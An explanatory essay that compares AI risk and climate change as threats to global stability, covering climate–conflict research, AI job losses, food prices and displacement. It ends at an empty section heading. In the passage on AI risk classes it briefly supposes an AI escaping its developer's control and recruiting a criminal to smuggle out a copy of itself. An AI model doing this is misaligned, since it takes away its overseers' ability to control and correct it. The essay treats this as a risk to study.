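# AI risk and climate change as threats to global stability: shared mechanisms and the limits of the comparison

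## What is being compared, and how such arguments are built

Artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change are human-made hazards that politicians, scientists and risk analysts describe as dangers to global stability. Global stability means the absence of large wars, widespread civil violence, state failure and breakdown of the systems that supply food, energy, money and order across many countries. The comparison spread after 2023 and became common in September 2026, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, listed "runaway" AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality together as "existential threats", as the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh reported in Arab News. Analysts disagree about which is worse, partly over the evidence and partly because they picture different disasters.

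### Ways for stability to fail

The mildest failure is unrest, meaning riots, violent protests and strikes, which may bring down a government without starting a war. Armed conflict, as the main datasets define it, is organised fighting that involves a state or rebel group and causes at least 25 battle deaths a year. Many researchers call it a war only if it causes 1,000 or more. In a civil war, a government fights organised opponents on its own territory. War between states is rarer, and far more dangerous when the states have nuclear weapons. A state collapses when its government can no longer collect taxes, police its territory or run basic services, as happened in Somalia after 1991. Worldwide collapse, which has no modern precedent, would mean such breakdowns in many countries at once, leaving no functioning outsider to send help.

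One failure can lead to another, but their causes differ, and evidence about one does not easily apply to another. For example, a finding that hot months bring more riots lends little support to a claim about nuclear war.

Two further terms describe scale. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does serious harm to people worldwide, for example by killing many millions. Existential risk is narrower and covers only the chance of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries. The distinction affects priorities because anyone who gives great weight to future generations may treat a small chance of permanent loss as worse than a large chance of a recoverable disaster.

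Beard and Kemp (2024) argue in *Existential Change* that whether climate change is an existential threat is the wrong question. A yes or no carries little information, because whether something threatens humanity's survival is a matter of likelihood. Climate change is also many processes at once, which reach different populations and interact with food supply, disease and political conflict. The meaning of "existential" is also unclear. Several well-known definitions depend on the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which nobody can assess without a view of what the future ought to contain. Rafizadeh, for example, defines existential threats as risks that could permanently halt humanity's progress, but then applies the word to sea-level rise in small island states, where a country may cease to exist but humanity would not.

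Beard and Kemp prefer to ask how much climate change adds, in a given scenario, to the overall risk of extinction or of the collapse of global industrial society. If a food crisis after a run of droughts led to a war between nuclear powers, a researcher who had asked only whether heat could make the planet uninhabitable would have answered no and missed the war. For the same reason, temperature alone does not determine the outcome. Beard and Kemp think 3 °C of warming could be manageable in a world of adaptive technology, cooperation and trust, but catastrophic in a world of deep inequality, international conflict and mass-produced autonomous weapons.

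Answering their question requires estimates of every hazard in the scenario and of how those hazards interact, and almost any hazard contributes something. The question also fits AI less well. Some arguments about AI involve other hazards, but others describe a direct route, in which AI systems themselves kill or permanently disempower people. For a direct route, it makes sense to ask how probable extinction is, even if nobody can answer with confidence.

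### The two hazards in late 2026

Climate change is the long-term warming caused by the build-up of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, together with the resulting shifts in rainfall, sea level and extreme weather. The UN World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the global average surface temperature from January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 average. The full-year figure will probably be higher because of a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean. The EU's Copernicus climate service puts the chance that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5 °C at over 99%, according to 潘 (2026), *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A single year above 1.5 °C does not breach the limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which concerns averages over decades.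 *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates governments' climate policies, projects that the long-term average will cross the limit around 2030. For 2100, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8 °C under current policies, 2.6 °C if countries carry out their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and about 2.1 °C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7 °C under current policies, with a range from 2.2 to 3.4 °C. UNEP drew on Climate Action Tracker's 2025 data, so the agreement between their projections is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were fully independent.

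Researchers describe the hazard from AI by the ways the technology could go wrong. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and most lists of risks come down to four classes. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a model that runs a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. Effects on society as a whole arise when many people, firms and AI systems react to one another,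 so that no single party could prevent the harm by behaving better. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts disruption of labour markets and damage to human autonomy under a similar heading. The classes can overlap, and reports group them differently. Bengio and colleagues treat accidents and loss of control together as malfunctions, while Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system beyond its developer's control might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of it, which would also be misuse.

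Warming has been measured in degrees for more than a century, while AI risk has no comparable scale. The OECD keeps a database of AI incidents, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compiles the records to August 2026, which describe harm to rights, physical safety and economic assets. But counts of past incidents are a poor guide to events that have not yet happened, such as an engineered pandemic. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave society unprotected. The temperature record is less of an advantage for questions of war and collapse, because precise measurements of warming do not establish whether hotter countries fight more.

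### From hazard to violence

Any argument that something destabilises societies has to connect a hazard to people who take up arms. Disaster researchers divide this connection into parts, starting with the hazard itself, which is the damaging event or process, such as a drought. Exposure is the people and property in its way, such as the farmers in the dry region and the cities that buy their grain. Vulnerability is how badly they would suffer. Farmers with irrigation, savings or insurance are less vulnerable because they can lose a season's rain without going hungry. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, usually works with these three parts, and Beard and Kemp note that other researchers want to add human response as a fourth. The response to a drought includes whether a government sends food to the region or sends soldiers against the people who ask for it. Violence comes last, and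 only where somebody has both a motive and the means to organise.

A response to a hazard can do more damage than the hazard itself. Beard and Kemp give the example of stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It would probably lower the risk in an average future. But if a nuclear war or another calamity stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had held back would arrive quickly, on top of the calamity. They also mention that fear of widely available weapons of mass destruction could be used to justify a mass surveillance state.

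The parts of the chain can move in opposite directions. Ocean heat and sea level are at record highs, but the number of countries that report having early-warning systems for several kinds of disaster rose from 56 in 2015 to 136 in 2025, according to WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning* (2026). A stronger storm may kill fewer people than a weaker one did a generation earlier. Anyone who projects violence from temperature alone assumes that exposure, vulnerability and response will stay the same.

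AI risk mostly fits the same scheme. In the example of the overloaded power line, the model's faulty decision is the hazard, the cities on the grid are exposed, and hospitals without backup generators are vulnerable. The response might be a simple repair, or a government might blame a rival's hackers and retaliate, turning a blackout into an international crisis. The scheme fits misuse and loss of control less well. An attacker, unlike a drought, looks for the weakest network and moves on when its owners repair it. Hazard then depends on vulnerability, and past losses become a poorer guide to future ones.

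Arguments of this kind also differ in the role they give the hazard. A trigger is the event that sets off violence at a particular moment, such as an assassination or a sudden rise in the price of bread. A threat multiplier seldom causes violence alone, but makes existing causes of violence more likely or more severe. The term comes from *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), in which the CNA Military Advisory Board, a panel of retired American admirals and generals, called climate change a threat multiplier for instability in already volatile regions. The board expected shortages of food and water there to push weak governments towards failure. Rafizadeh has since applied the term to inequality, and WAM quotes Celeste Saulo, the secretary-general of the World Meteorological Organization, calling El Niño a "risk multiplier".

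Suppose a hazard raises the yearly chance of civil war by half in every country. A 2% chance becomes 3%, while a 0.1% chance becomes 0.15%, an increase one-twentieth the size. The hazard therefore does most of its harm where other causes are already at work. In both countries, a third of later civil wars would be due to the hazard, but nobody could identify which ones. Historians can often name the trigger of a particular war, but they can detect a multiplier only by comparing many places or many years.

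Part of the case against AI also has this form. In these arguments, AI gives a better tool to a group that already wants to attack a city, or a new reason for distrust to a government that already distrusts its neighbour. Loss of control over AI does not fit this form because it would not require an existing conflict between people.

### A worked example

The figures that follow are invented as well and describe no real country. They give the chances, over one decade, of four steps:

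- A severe drought strikes a farming region: 0.9.
- If it does, many households lose most of their income: 0.5.
- If they do, the government fails to provide relief: 0.3.
- If it fails, armed conflict breaks out: 0.1.

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. To find the chance of the whole sequence, one multiplies them:

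0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

Every step in the story is plausible, and the drought is close to certain, but the whole sequence happens in only about one decade out of 74.

But a hazard can do harm by more than one route. If the drought also raises food prices in the capital, a similar calculation might give a 2% chance of conflict through food riots. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one led to conflict would be 1 − (0.9865 × 0.98), or about 3.3%. That is slightly less than the sum of the two, because both would occur in some decades. In practice the routes would not be independent, because both begin with the same drought and involve the same government. A decade with conflict by one route is therefore more likely to have conflict by the other. This greater overlap lowers the combined chance, though not below the 2% of the larger route. Drought could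 therefore still cause conflict even if a critic refuted the story about farmers, and a hazard with many modest routes may be more dangerous than one with a single vivid route.

Uncertainty about one link makes the total uncertain by the same factor. If researchers cannot tell whether the chance of conflict after failed relief is 0.05 or 0.2, the total for the farming route could be 0.68% or 2.7%, a fourfold difference. Uncertainty about the drought matters much less, since even a certain drought would raise the total only from 1.35% to 1.5%. If each of the three weaker links might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could lie anywhere from 0.17% to 10.8%.

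Arguments about climate change and conflict often resemble this example. The first link is well established and the later ones are uncertain, so better temperature measurements would hardly improve the estimate. With AI, the first link is often uncertain too, because it is unclear whether systems will be able to do the harm in question and whether anyone, or any system, will use that ability. Research on the AI hazard itself can therefore still change the overall estimate a great deal.

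The method is easy to abuse. Extra detail makes a story more convincing, even though each added step can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. A sceptic can also split a chain into ten steps, give each a modest probability, and get a result near zero. Estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened guards against this. For example, a step that looked remote at the outset may become quite likely once a government has left a region hungry for months.

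Even when the product is calculated carefully, the 1.35% includes conflicts that would have broken out in that country without any drought. To estimate how much the drought adds, we need to know how often conflict occurs in similar places, or in the same place, when the rains are good.

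## Lost income and violence inside states

Climate change and AI could both cause violence by taking away people's earnings, whether through drought or automation. In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) set out the versions of this argument that they thought had the best support, though they said the evidence was often inconclusive.

One version of the argument is that lost income makes recruitment easier, because an armed group has to offer a recruit more than he gives up by leaving his work. A farm labourer who earns $3 a day will stay on the farm if a rebel group's pay, loot and protection are worth only $2 a day to him after he allows for the danger. If the harvest fails and his earnings drop to $1, he is better off joining, even if he dislikes the government no more than before.

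A loss of income can also make people angry, especially if it hits one group and spares its neighbours, or if they blame it on a ruler or a minority who did not cause it. Meanwhile, the government collects less tax, so it has less to spend on police, soldiers and relief just when it needs them most. Its rivals may take the chance to attack.

But a poor harvest also leaves less to steal and less food for a marching army. Mach, Kraan and colleagues point out in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019) that scarcity sometimes leads people to cooperate over what remains, or keeps them too busy finding food to fight. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether a poor harvest makes violence more or less likely.

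### Comparing a place with itself

Nigeria is hotter than Norway and has had more civil conflict. Hsiang and colleagues use this pair of countries to explain why such comparisons reveal nothing about heat. The two also differ in history, income, institutions and much else, and no list of statistical controls could cover every difference. Panel studies, which follow many places over many years, avoid the problem by comparing Nigeria in its hotter years with Nigeria in its cooler ones. The standard model is:

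conflict in place *i* and year *t* = β × climate in *i* and *t* + μ*ᵢ* + θ*ₜ* + error

The constant μ*ᵢ* accounts for permanent differences between places, such as terrain or colonial past. The constant θ*ₜ* accounts for events that affect every place in the same year, such as a worldwide recession. β is the remaining change in conflict associated with an unusual year in a given place. The link is unlikely to run from conflict to weather, because fighting cannot cause a hot year.

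As a hypothetical example, suppose one district has an armed clash in 20% of ordinary years and 23% of hot years, while another has one in 2% of ordinary years and 2.3% of hot years. The tenfold gap between the districts could have many causes. A panel study tries to isolate the rise within each district, where the chance of a clash is 15% higher in a hot year than in an ordinary one.

Researchers usually report the effect per standard deviation of temperature, a measure of how much a place's temperature typically varies from year to year. If a district's temperature falls within 0.5 °C of its average in about two years out of three, one standard deviation is roughly 0.5 °C, and about one year in six is hotter than average by at least that much. In parts of the tropics, the temperature hardly varies between years, so modest warming amounts to several standard deviations.

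Because poverty predicts conflict, many researchers hold income constant when they estimate the effect of temperature on conflict. This is a mistake, because heat may cause conflict by making people poorer, and the estimate would then leave out that effect. If heat acted only through income, they would conclude that it has no effect. Hsiang and colleagues excluded results obtained this way.

### The pooled estimates

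Their paper is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of results from earlier studies. It covers 60 studies of events ranging from assaults and police violence to riots, land invasions and civil war. Where the original researchers had used a weaker method and the data were available, Hsiang and colleagues reanalysed the data with the model above. For studies of the period since 1950, they expressed each result as the percentage change in conflict for each standard deviation of change towards warmer conditions or towards lower or more extreme rainfall.

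The median effect was a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in violence between groups. Averages that gave more weight to precise studies were lower, at 2.3% and 11.1%. All 27 modern estimates involving temperature pointed towards more conflict in warmer conditions, which would be very unlikely if temperature had no effect. But the effects on group conflict varied widely, with the middle 90% of their estimated distribution running from a 5% decrease to a 32% increase. Poorer populations appeared to respond more strongly. In rich countries, civil war is rare and did not appear to depend strongly on climate, although violent crime rose with heat.

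Two years later, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) repeated the analysis with 55 studies in *Climate and Conflict* and got almost the same result. Each standard deviation of extra heat was associated with 2.4% more violence between individuals and 11.3% more between groups. They estimated the effect of rainfall on group conflict at 3.5% over two periods combined.

These are relative increases, so a 2% yearly chance of civil war would rise only to about 2.2%. The paper projected that most inhabited places would warm by 2 to 4 standard deviations by 2050, and its average effect for temperature alone was a 13.2% increase in group conflict per standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives 26 to 53% more group conflict than in a world without warming, a projection that alarmed many readers in 2013.

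Newer evidence has lowered that figure. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) found smaller average effects in a much larger sample of 80 studies, though they were still clearly above zero. In *Climate change and conflict*, a column on the results, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel project that the average change in climate expected by 2050 would raise group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8% and violence between individuals by 3.8 to 7.6%. For group conflict, that is about 2.5% per standard deviation of warming if they assumed the same 2 to 4 standard deviations as in 2013, or about 5% if they assumed half as much warming. Either figure is less than half the 2015 estimate.

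### The dispute over pooling

Well before that revision, 26 researchers had objected to the method in *One effect to rule them all* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014). They argued that the pooled studies overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. Of the 22 studies of modern group conflict, 19 included African countries, and more than half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. The researchers also doubted that a single average could mean much when it combined non-violent land seizures with major civil wars, and heatwaves with excess rain.

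Buhaug and colleagues' most serious criticism was of how the meta-analysis selected its evidence. For the effect of a country's rainfall on civil conflict, it relied on one peer-reviewed result from 2004 and left out several later papers that reached different conclusions. It also took only one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect. They reran the analysis with only conflicts between governments and organised armed opponents, included every main climate variable, and measured the effect of each year's climate on conflict in the following year. The median effect fell to 3.5% per standard deviation, and the range around it included large effects in both directions.

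Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) rejected nearly all of these criticisms in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*. In reply to the criticism about overlap, they said their result stayed statistically significant even if every pair of studies had a correlation of 0.7. They defended pooling the studies by pointing out that their model allowed the effect to differ between places and kinds of conflict. To test for selection, they added copies of the study least favourable to their conclusion, as if they had overlooked others exactly like it. With 20 copies, which nearly doubled the sample, the average effect was still 8.2%. They needed more than 80 copies before they could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

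They also criticized the reanalysis itself for a coding error that dropped a large temperature effect, and for a one-year lag that excluded conflict in the hot or dry year itself, which most of the original studies had examined. In a short rejoinder, *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) conceded a minor coding error but maintained that their main concerns stood.

Part of the dispute was about what kind of interval to use. Hsiang and colleagues give the example of a hundred people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Their average age is about 50, and we can be fairly sure that the average of the wider population they came from is between 45 and 56, but the next person to walk in could be almost any age from 1 to 100. Hsiang and colleagues use this example to accuse their critics of confusing the spread of the data with uncertainty about the average, and they have the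 better argument on the narrow question of whether the average effect is zero. But a government that wants to know what a hot year will do in its own country is like someone guessing the next person's age, so it needs to consider the spread, which includes some effects below zero.

The corrected figures also support the critics more than the tone of the reply suggests. Hsiang and colleagues used the critics' selection of studies, added together the effects in the same year and the next, and obtained 4.1% per standard deviation for all climate variables. That is reliably above zero, but well under half of the 11.1% they had published a year earlier. Only the estimate for temperature alone, at 11.2%, stayed close to the original. The 2024 meta-analysis has since brought the overall average closer to the critics' view, though it remains above zero.

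A separate objection is that researchers have favoured accessible places with existing conflicts over the places most vulnerable to climate change. In *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, Adams, Ide and colleagues (2018) estimated that countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths appear in the literature almost three times as often as less violent countries, other factors being equal. Someone who looks only at countries at war will find that droughts came before some of the wars, but will miss the droughts that passed peacefully. Adams and colleagues concluded that the literature overstates the link between climate and conflict and cannot explain why many places under climatic stress stay at peace.

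Levy (2018) replied, in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, that a biased choice of cases is worth knowing about but is no reason to lower the estimate of climate's effect. One of the studies at issue, for example, compared two regions of the Middle East with similar climatic stress and different outcomes, and concluded that others had exaggerated the role of climate. Levy is right that a study of a violent region can still find no effect. The bias also matters less for panel studies that cover every country on a continent, including peaceful ones. But the bias is still a good reason not to apply African results to places researchers have hardly studied.

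### The expert assessment of 2019

By the late 2010s, the same few research groups had been contradicting one another for a decade. Mach and colleagues tried expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical judgements from experts when data do not settle a question. The organisers considered about 65 scholars and invited 12, chosen to differ in discipline and in their earlier conclusions about climate and conflict, and 11 accepted. Members of the panel noted on the website New Security Beat that it included Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug, two of the fiercest opponents in the earlier dispute.

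Each expert read relevant literature and was then interviewed for six to eight hours. To limit overconfidence, the interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before best guesses, and had the experts explain how they might be wrong. The group then met for two days of discussion, after which each member could revise their figures in private. Most revisions were small. The experts assessed organised armed conflict within countries, excluding individual crime and war between states.

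The experts' best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%, and every expert's uncertainty range included 10%. On average, they estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts to date. They put the probability of a substantial increase in risk, compared with today's climate, at 13% with warming of about 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and 26% with about 4 °C. Individual answers for 4 °C ranged from 10% to 50%.

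The last two figures are the experts' confidence that the increase in conflict would be substantial, meaning that its effects would be severe and widespread. The 13% figure for 2 °C of warming is therefore not a predicted rise in the number of wars. The experts had to assume that societies would keep their present levels of wealth, population and government capacity, which makes the scenarios easier to judge but less realistic as forecasts.

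The panel also ranked 16 causes and judged four to be the most influential so far: low socioeconomic development, weak state capability, inequality between groups such as ethnic communities, and a recent history of violent conflict. The experts ranked climate low on the list, judged its influence to be the most uncertain of all, and had low confidence in every explanation of how it works.

The panel's findings are the judgements of eleven people rather than measurements, and those people had written much of the research they were judging. Their agreement is still some evidence, because the panel was chosen for its differences and included former opponents. If climate had no effect on violence, or a dominant one, at least some members should have said so.

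The experts ranked lasting poverty among the strongest causes of conflict. They ranked sudden economic shocks, such as failed harvests, much lower, although they thought these shocks were one of the most likely links between climate and conflict. This complicates the income argument, because a drought acts mainly on a weaker cause. To act on the stronger one, it would have to keep a country poor for decades.

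### Does the effect run through income?

If bad weather leads to violence by making people poorer, a programme that replaces lost income should weaken the link. Burke and colleagues describe three tests of this, each of which compares places before and after a programme reached them with places it had not reached. India's rural employment guarantee weakened the link between poor monsoons and violence in the Naxalite rebellion, a long-running Maoist insurgency. Cash transfers in Indonesia weakened the link between rainfall and suicide. In Mexico, a cash transfer programme weakened the link between heat and homicide, but the effect of heat returned to its former level over the next five years.

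Protecting crops has had similar results. Rainfall had a much weaker association with violence where Indonesian farmers had irrigation. In China between 1470 and 1900, droughts led to fewer peasant revolts in areas that had adopted the drought-resistant sweet potato.

Hsiang and colleagues cite an Indian study that compared districts with and without irrigation dams. The dams made local farm income less dependent on rain, yet poor rains were still associated with riots in the districts that had dams. Local farm income therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

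Heat may also act on people directly. Burke and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers varied the room temperature while volunteers in Nairobi and in Berkeley, California, played games that let them destroy one another's winnings. In the hotter rooms, Nairobi participants from politically disadvantaged ethnic groups became more destructive. Lost income cannot explain the difference, because no wage or harvest was at stake, though destroying winnings in a game is very different from rebelling. The result fits field data from Africa, where conflict is more likely when a politically weak group gets less rain than its better-connected neighbours. Resentment over who holds power seems to affect how people respond to a shock, whether or not the shock makes them poor.

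### From a hot year to decades of warming

Panel studies measure the effects of a single unusual year. For several reasons, those effects need not carry over to climate change, which changes what conditions are usual.

People adapt to lasting changes, which would make the long-run effect smaller than the yearly one. A farmer harmed by a single hot summer may plant a different crop, dig a well, or change trades once every summer is hot. But losses can also build up. A household that sells its goats to get through one dry year cannot sell them again in the next. A government may borrow to pay for relief once and then find that nobody will lend. In these cases, ten bad years in a row could do more than ten times the harm of one.

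Panel studies can also show an effect when climate changes only the timing of conflict. If a drought brings forward by a year an uprising that would have happened anyway, a panel study would find more conflict in the drought year, although the total number of uprisings had not changed. In their reply, Hsiang and colleagues added the next year's effect, which detects a shift of one year but not of five. An effect of 11% per standard deviation also does not mean that climate caused 11% of past conflicts, because more conflict in hot years and less in cool years can cancel out over a century.

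Warming will also push temperatures in many places beyond the range of the data. In a tropical region that warms by 4 standard deviations, an ordinary year in 2050 would be hotter than almost any year in the historical record. Researchers who apply their estimates to such a year assume that the relationship stays the same. Mach and colleagues consider this highly uncertain because future conflict will also depend on economic development, the strength of states and international cooperation. The evidence also comes mostly from the decades after 1945, when colonial empires were breaking up and leaving weak new states behind, a situation that will not recur in the same form.

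Hsiang and colleagues grant that future populations might adapt in new ways, but they see little sign of it so far. Much of the evidence that heat leads to group violence comes from Africa and the tropics, where people have had the most time to get used to heat, but no study had measured adaptation in terms of conflict when Hsiang and colleagues wrote. The 2024 projections also leave out unprecedented policies, so they are best read as estimates of what warming would do if people kept responding to heat as they do now.

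### Job losses from AI

Researchers have studied the link between climate hazards and violence extensively and continue to disagree about it. With AI, even the amount of income people are losing is still unclear.

The most discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to track employment in occupations that AI is well suited to, such as software development and customer service. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The pattern remained after the economists controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so shrinking technology companies alone did not explain it. In an August 2026 update, they put employment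 of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but reported no widespread displacement.

Other studies have found smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found practically no change in earnings or hours. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no discernible disruption in the American mix of occupations in the 33 months after the release of ChatGPT. These results are compatible with those of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, because a firm that stops hiring beginners harms people who never appear in its records, and beginners are too few to move a national average. The Danish and Yale studies predate the much more capable models of 2026, so they cannot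 show that the losses will stay small.

No study yet links job losses from AI to armed conflict, and the losses are too recent and limited to expect one. The closest evidence comes from older machines. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England began to smash the threshing machines that had taken over their winter work. The unrest, known as the Captain Swing riots, grew to about 3,000 incidents. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth traced the spread of the machines in *Rage against the Machines* (2020) and found more riots in the parishes that had them.

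Parishes with riots might have differed from others in ways besides their machines, so Caprettini and Voth also looked at the soil. Heavy soils suit wheat, and wheat farmers had the most reason to buy a thresher. Parishes with heavier soil had more machines and more riots, which suggests that the machines were a cause. As the recruitment argument predicts, labourers rioted less where they had other work within reach, and the machines led to more rioting where enclosure, the conversion of common land to private property, had already impoverished them.

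The largest revolt against labour-saving machines in English history, the Swing riots of 1830, fell well short of the threshold for armed conflict. The rioters burned barns and demanded higher wages, but they are not known to have killed anyone. The government hanged 19 of them and transported about 500 to Australia.

In modern democracies the reaction has mostly appeared in how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Robots may already have pushed a voter out of a better job, so his current job is a poor measure of how automation has affected him. The researchers therefore estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread. People more exposed to robots by this measure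 gave more support to the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for views on immigration and cultural attitudes. Voting for a radical party is a lawful way to express a grievance, and it does not show that voters would otherwise have turned to violence.

### Why rich countries may respond differently

The argument about recruitment and revenue gives reasons to expect little armed conflict from AI job losses in rich countries. A laid-off programmer in Ohio has savings, unemployment benefits or relatives to rely on, and a fair chance of finding another job. There is no rebel army nearby to join, and the police would probably intervene early if anyone tried to form one. The results on safety nets and on civil war in rich countries support this expectation, as does the expert panel's ranking of poverty and weak states among the main causes of conflict.

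A drought destroys output, which makes both farmers and the government poorer. Automation, by contrast, normally raises output and moves income from workers to the owners of machines. AI may therefore give a state that taxes profits effectively more money for police and benefits, which a drought makes harder to fund. A state that depends on payroll taxes could still lose revenue.

Workers displaced by AI could have a worse grievance, however, because they can name the company that sold the software and the employer that bought it, while people who lose income to a drought have no one so specific to blame. Their losses may also last longer. Farm labourers go back to work when a drought ends, but a translator or junior accountant whose occupation disappears may never earn as much again. People in that position are more likely to strike, riot or vote for radical parties than to start a war,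 but repeated unrest that leaves a rich country unable to govern also makes it less stable.

Poorer countries have less protection against lost income. The Philippines earns a large part of its export income from call centres and other office services for foreign firms. If AI took over that work, the country could lose wages and tax revenue at the same time, while the profits went to companies abroad. Its position would then be much like that of a farming region after a failed harvest.

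## Food prices, displacement, disinformation and weakened governments

Lost income seldom leads to rebellion where the government can still send relief, police the streets and make promises that people believe. A government loses this capacity when it runs out of money, administrators or obedient soldiers. It may also keep its capacity but lose public trust, if citizens decide that its courts, elections and officials are no longer fair. In both cases, people have more reason to settle disputes by force instead of bringing them to the state. Most climate research on weakened governments concerns capacity, while most AI research on them concerns trust.

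### Harvests, bread prices and riots

Most grain is not exported, so a shortfall in one large exporter can raise the world price sharply. In 2010 a heatwave and drought cut Russia's grain harvest by more than a third. The Russian government banned exports that August, and by early 2011 the world price of wheat had roughly doubled. Poor families in importing countries may spend half their income on food, and where the state subsidises bread, they tend to hold the government responsible for its price.

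Bellemare (2015), in *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest*, tested whether high food prices cause unrest. He compared monthly world food prices from 1990 to 2011 with the number of news stories about food-related riots, strikes and demonstrations. Because unrest can itself raise prices by closing ports and roads, he used only the price changes that natural disasters could account for, assuming that disasters affect unrest worldwide only through food prices. He found that higher prices led to more unrest, but greater volatility did not. In a summary of the work, *When Do Food Prices Cause Social Unrest?* (2014), he reported that volatility was, if anything, associated with less unrest.

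The assumption about disasters is open to doubt. A flood can cause protests because the government botched the rescue, even if food prices don't change. The result also concerns unrest across the whole world, most of it far below the threshold of armed conflict, and a single global data series cannot show which countries are at risk. Later studies addressed some of these limits. Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard, in *Global food prices, regime type, and urban unrest in the developing world* (2015), found that high world prices led to more protests and riots in African and Asian cities in democracies than in those in autocracies, partly because democracies let people protest. Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke, in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (2020), found that higher food prices reduced battles over territory in farming areas, where they raised farmers' incomes, but increased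 violent theft of crops. In areas that grew no crops, higher prices increased both.

Panel studies of weather and conflict also miss effects that pass through world food prices. These studies fit a separate constant for each year, which absorbs a jump in the world price of wheat. If a Russian drought causes a riot in Cairo by raising that price, the standard model's estimate of climate effects leaves the riot out.

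Bad weather is only one cause of high food prices. In 2007 and 2008 the price of rice tripled within months although harvests were good, largely because India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales and importers rushed to buy. Haiti's prime minister lost his office in the riots that followed. Governments can therefore cause a food crisis without a drought, and they can prevent a drought from causing one by keeping trade open. On New Security Beat, Bellemare advised governments to keep food affordable for city dwellers, often by retaining subsidies, especially where people already have other grievances, citing Tunisia and Egypt at the end of 2010 as examples.

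### Displacement within borders

People who can no longer live off their land may move, and the largest projections of such movement come from the World Bank. Its *Groundswell Part 2* (2021) projected that water shortages, falling crop yields and rising seas could cause up to 216 million people in six regions to move within their own countries by 2050, 86 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers modelled where people would live with and without these changes, and counted the difference as climate migrants. Their most favourable scenario, with low emissions and more equal development, gave 44 million.

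The higher figure, 216 million, includes only people who move within their own countries, though news reports sometimes present it as a forecast of refugees at the borders of rich countries. Because the model did not cover movement across borders, the figure is also not evidence that few people will cross them.

Drought can prevent people from migrating far by destroying the savings they would need for the journey. Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri found in *The Migration Response to Increasing Temperatures* (2016) that warming increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest. People also prefer to move to places where they have relatives, speak the language and may legally work. Many who flee a disaster soon go home. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre recorded 45.8 million displacements due to disasters in 2024, but only 9.8 million people were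 still displaced by disasters at the end of the year. Some of the difference arises because the same person can be displaced more than once.

The burden of climate displacement therefore falls mainly on towns in the same poor countries, which have to find housing, water and jobs for the newcomers. It is much less clear that displacement leads to war. A University of East Anglia study of 157 countries between 2006 and 2015, which Pacific Standard described in *A New Report Links Climate Change, the Arab Spring, and Mass Migration*, found no general causal link from climate through conflict to migration across borders. The only exception was between 2010 and 2012 in the countries of the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia. Drought may matter once a regime is already in trouble, or the link may be a coincidence in a small group of neighbours going through the same political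 upheaval.

### When disasters precede fighting

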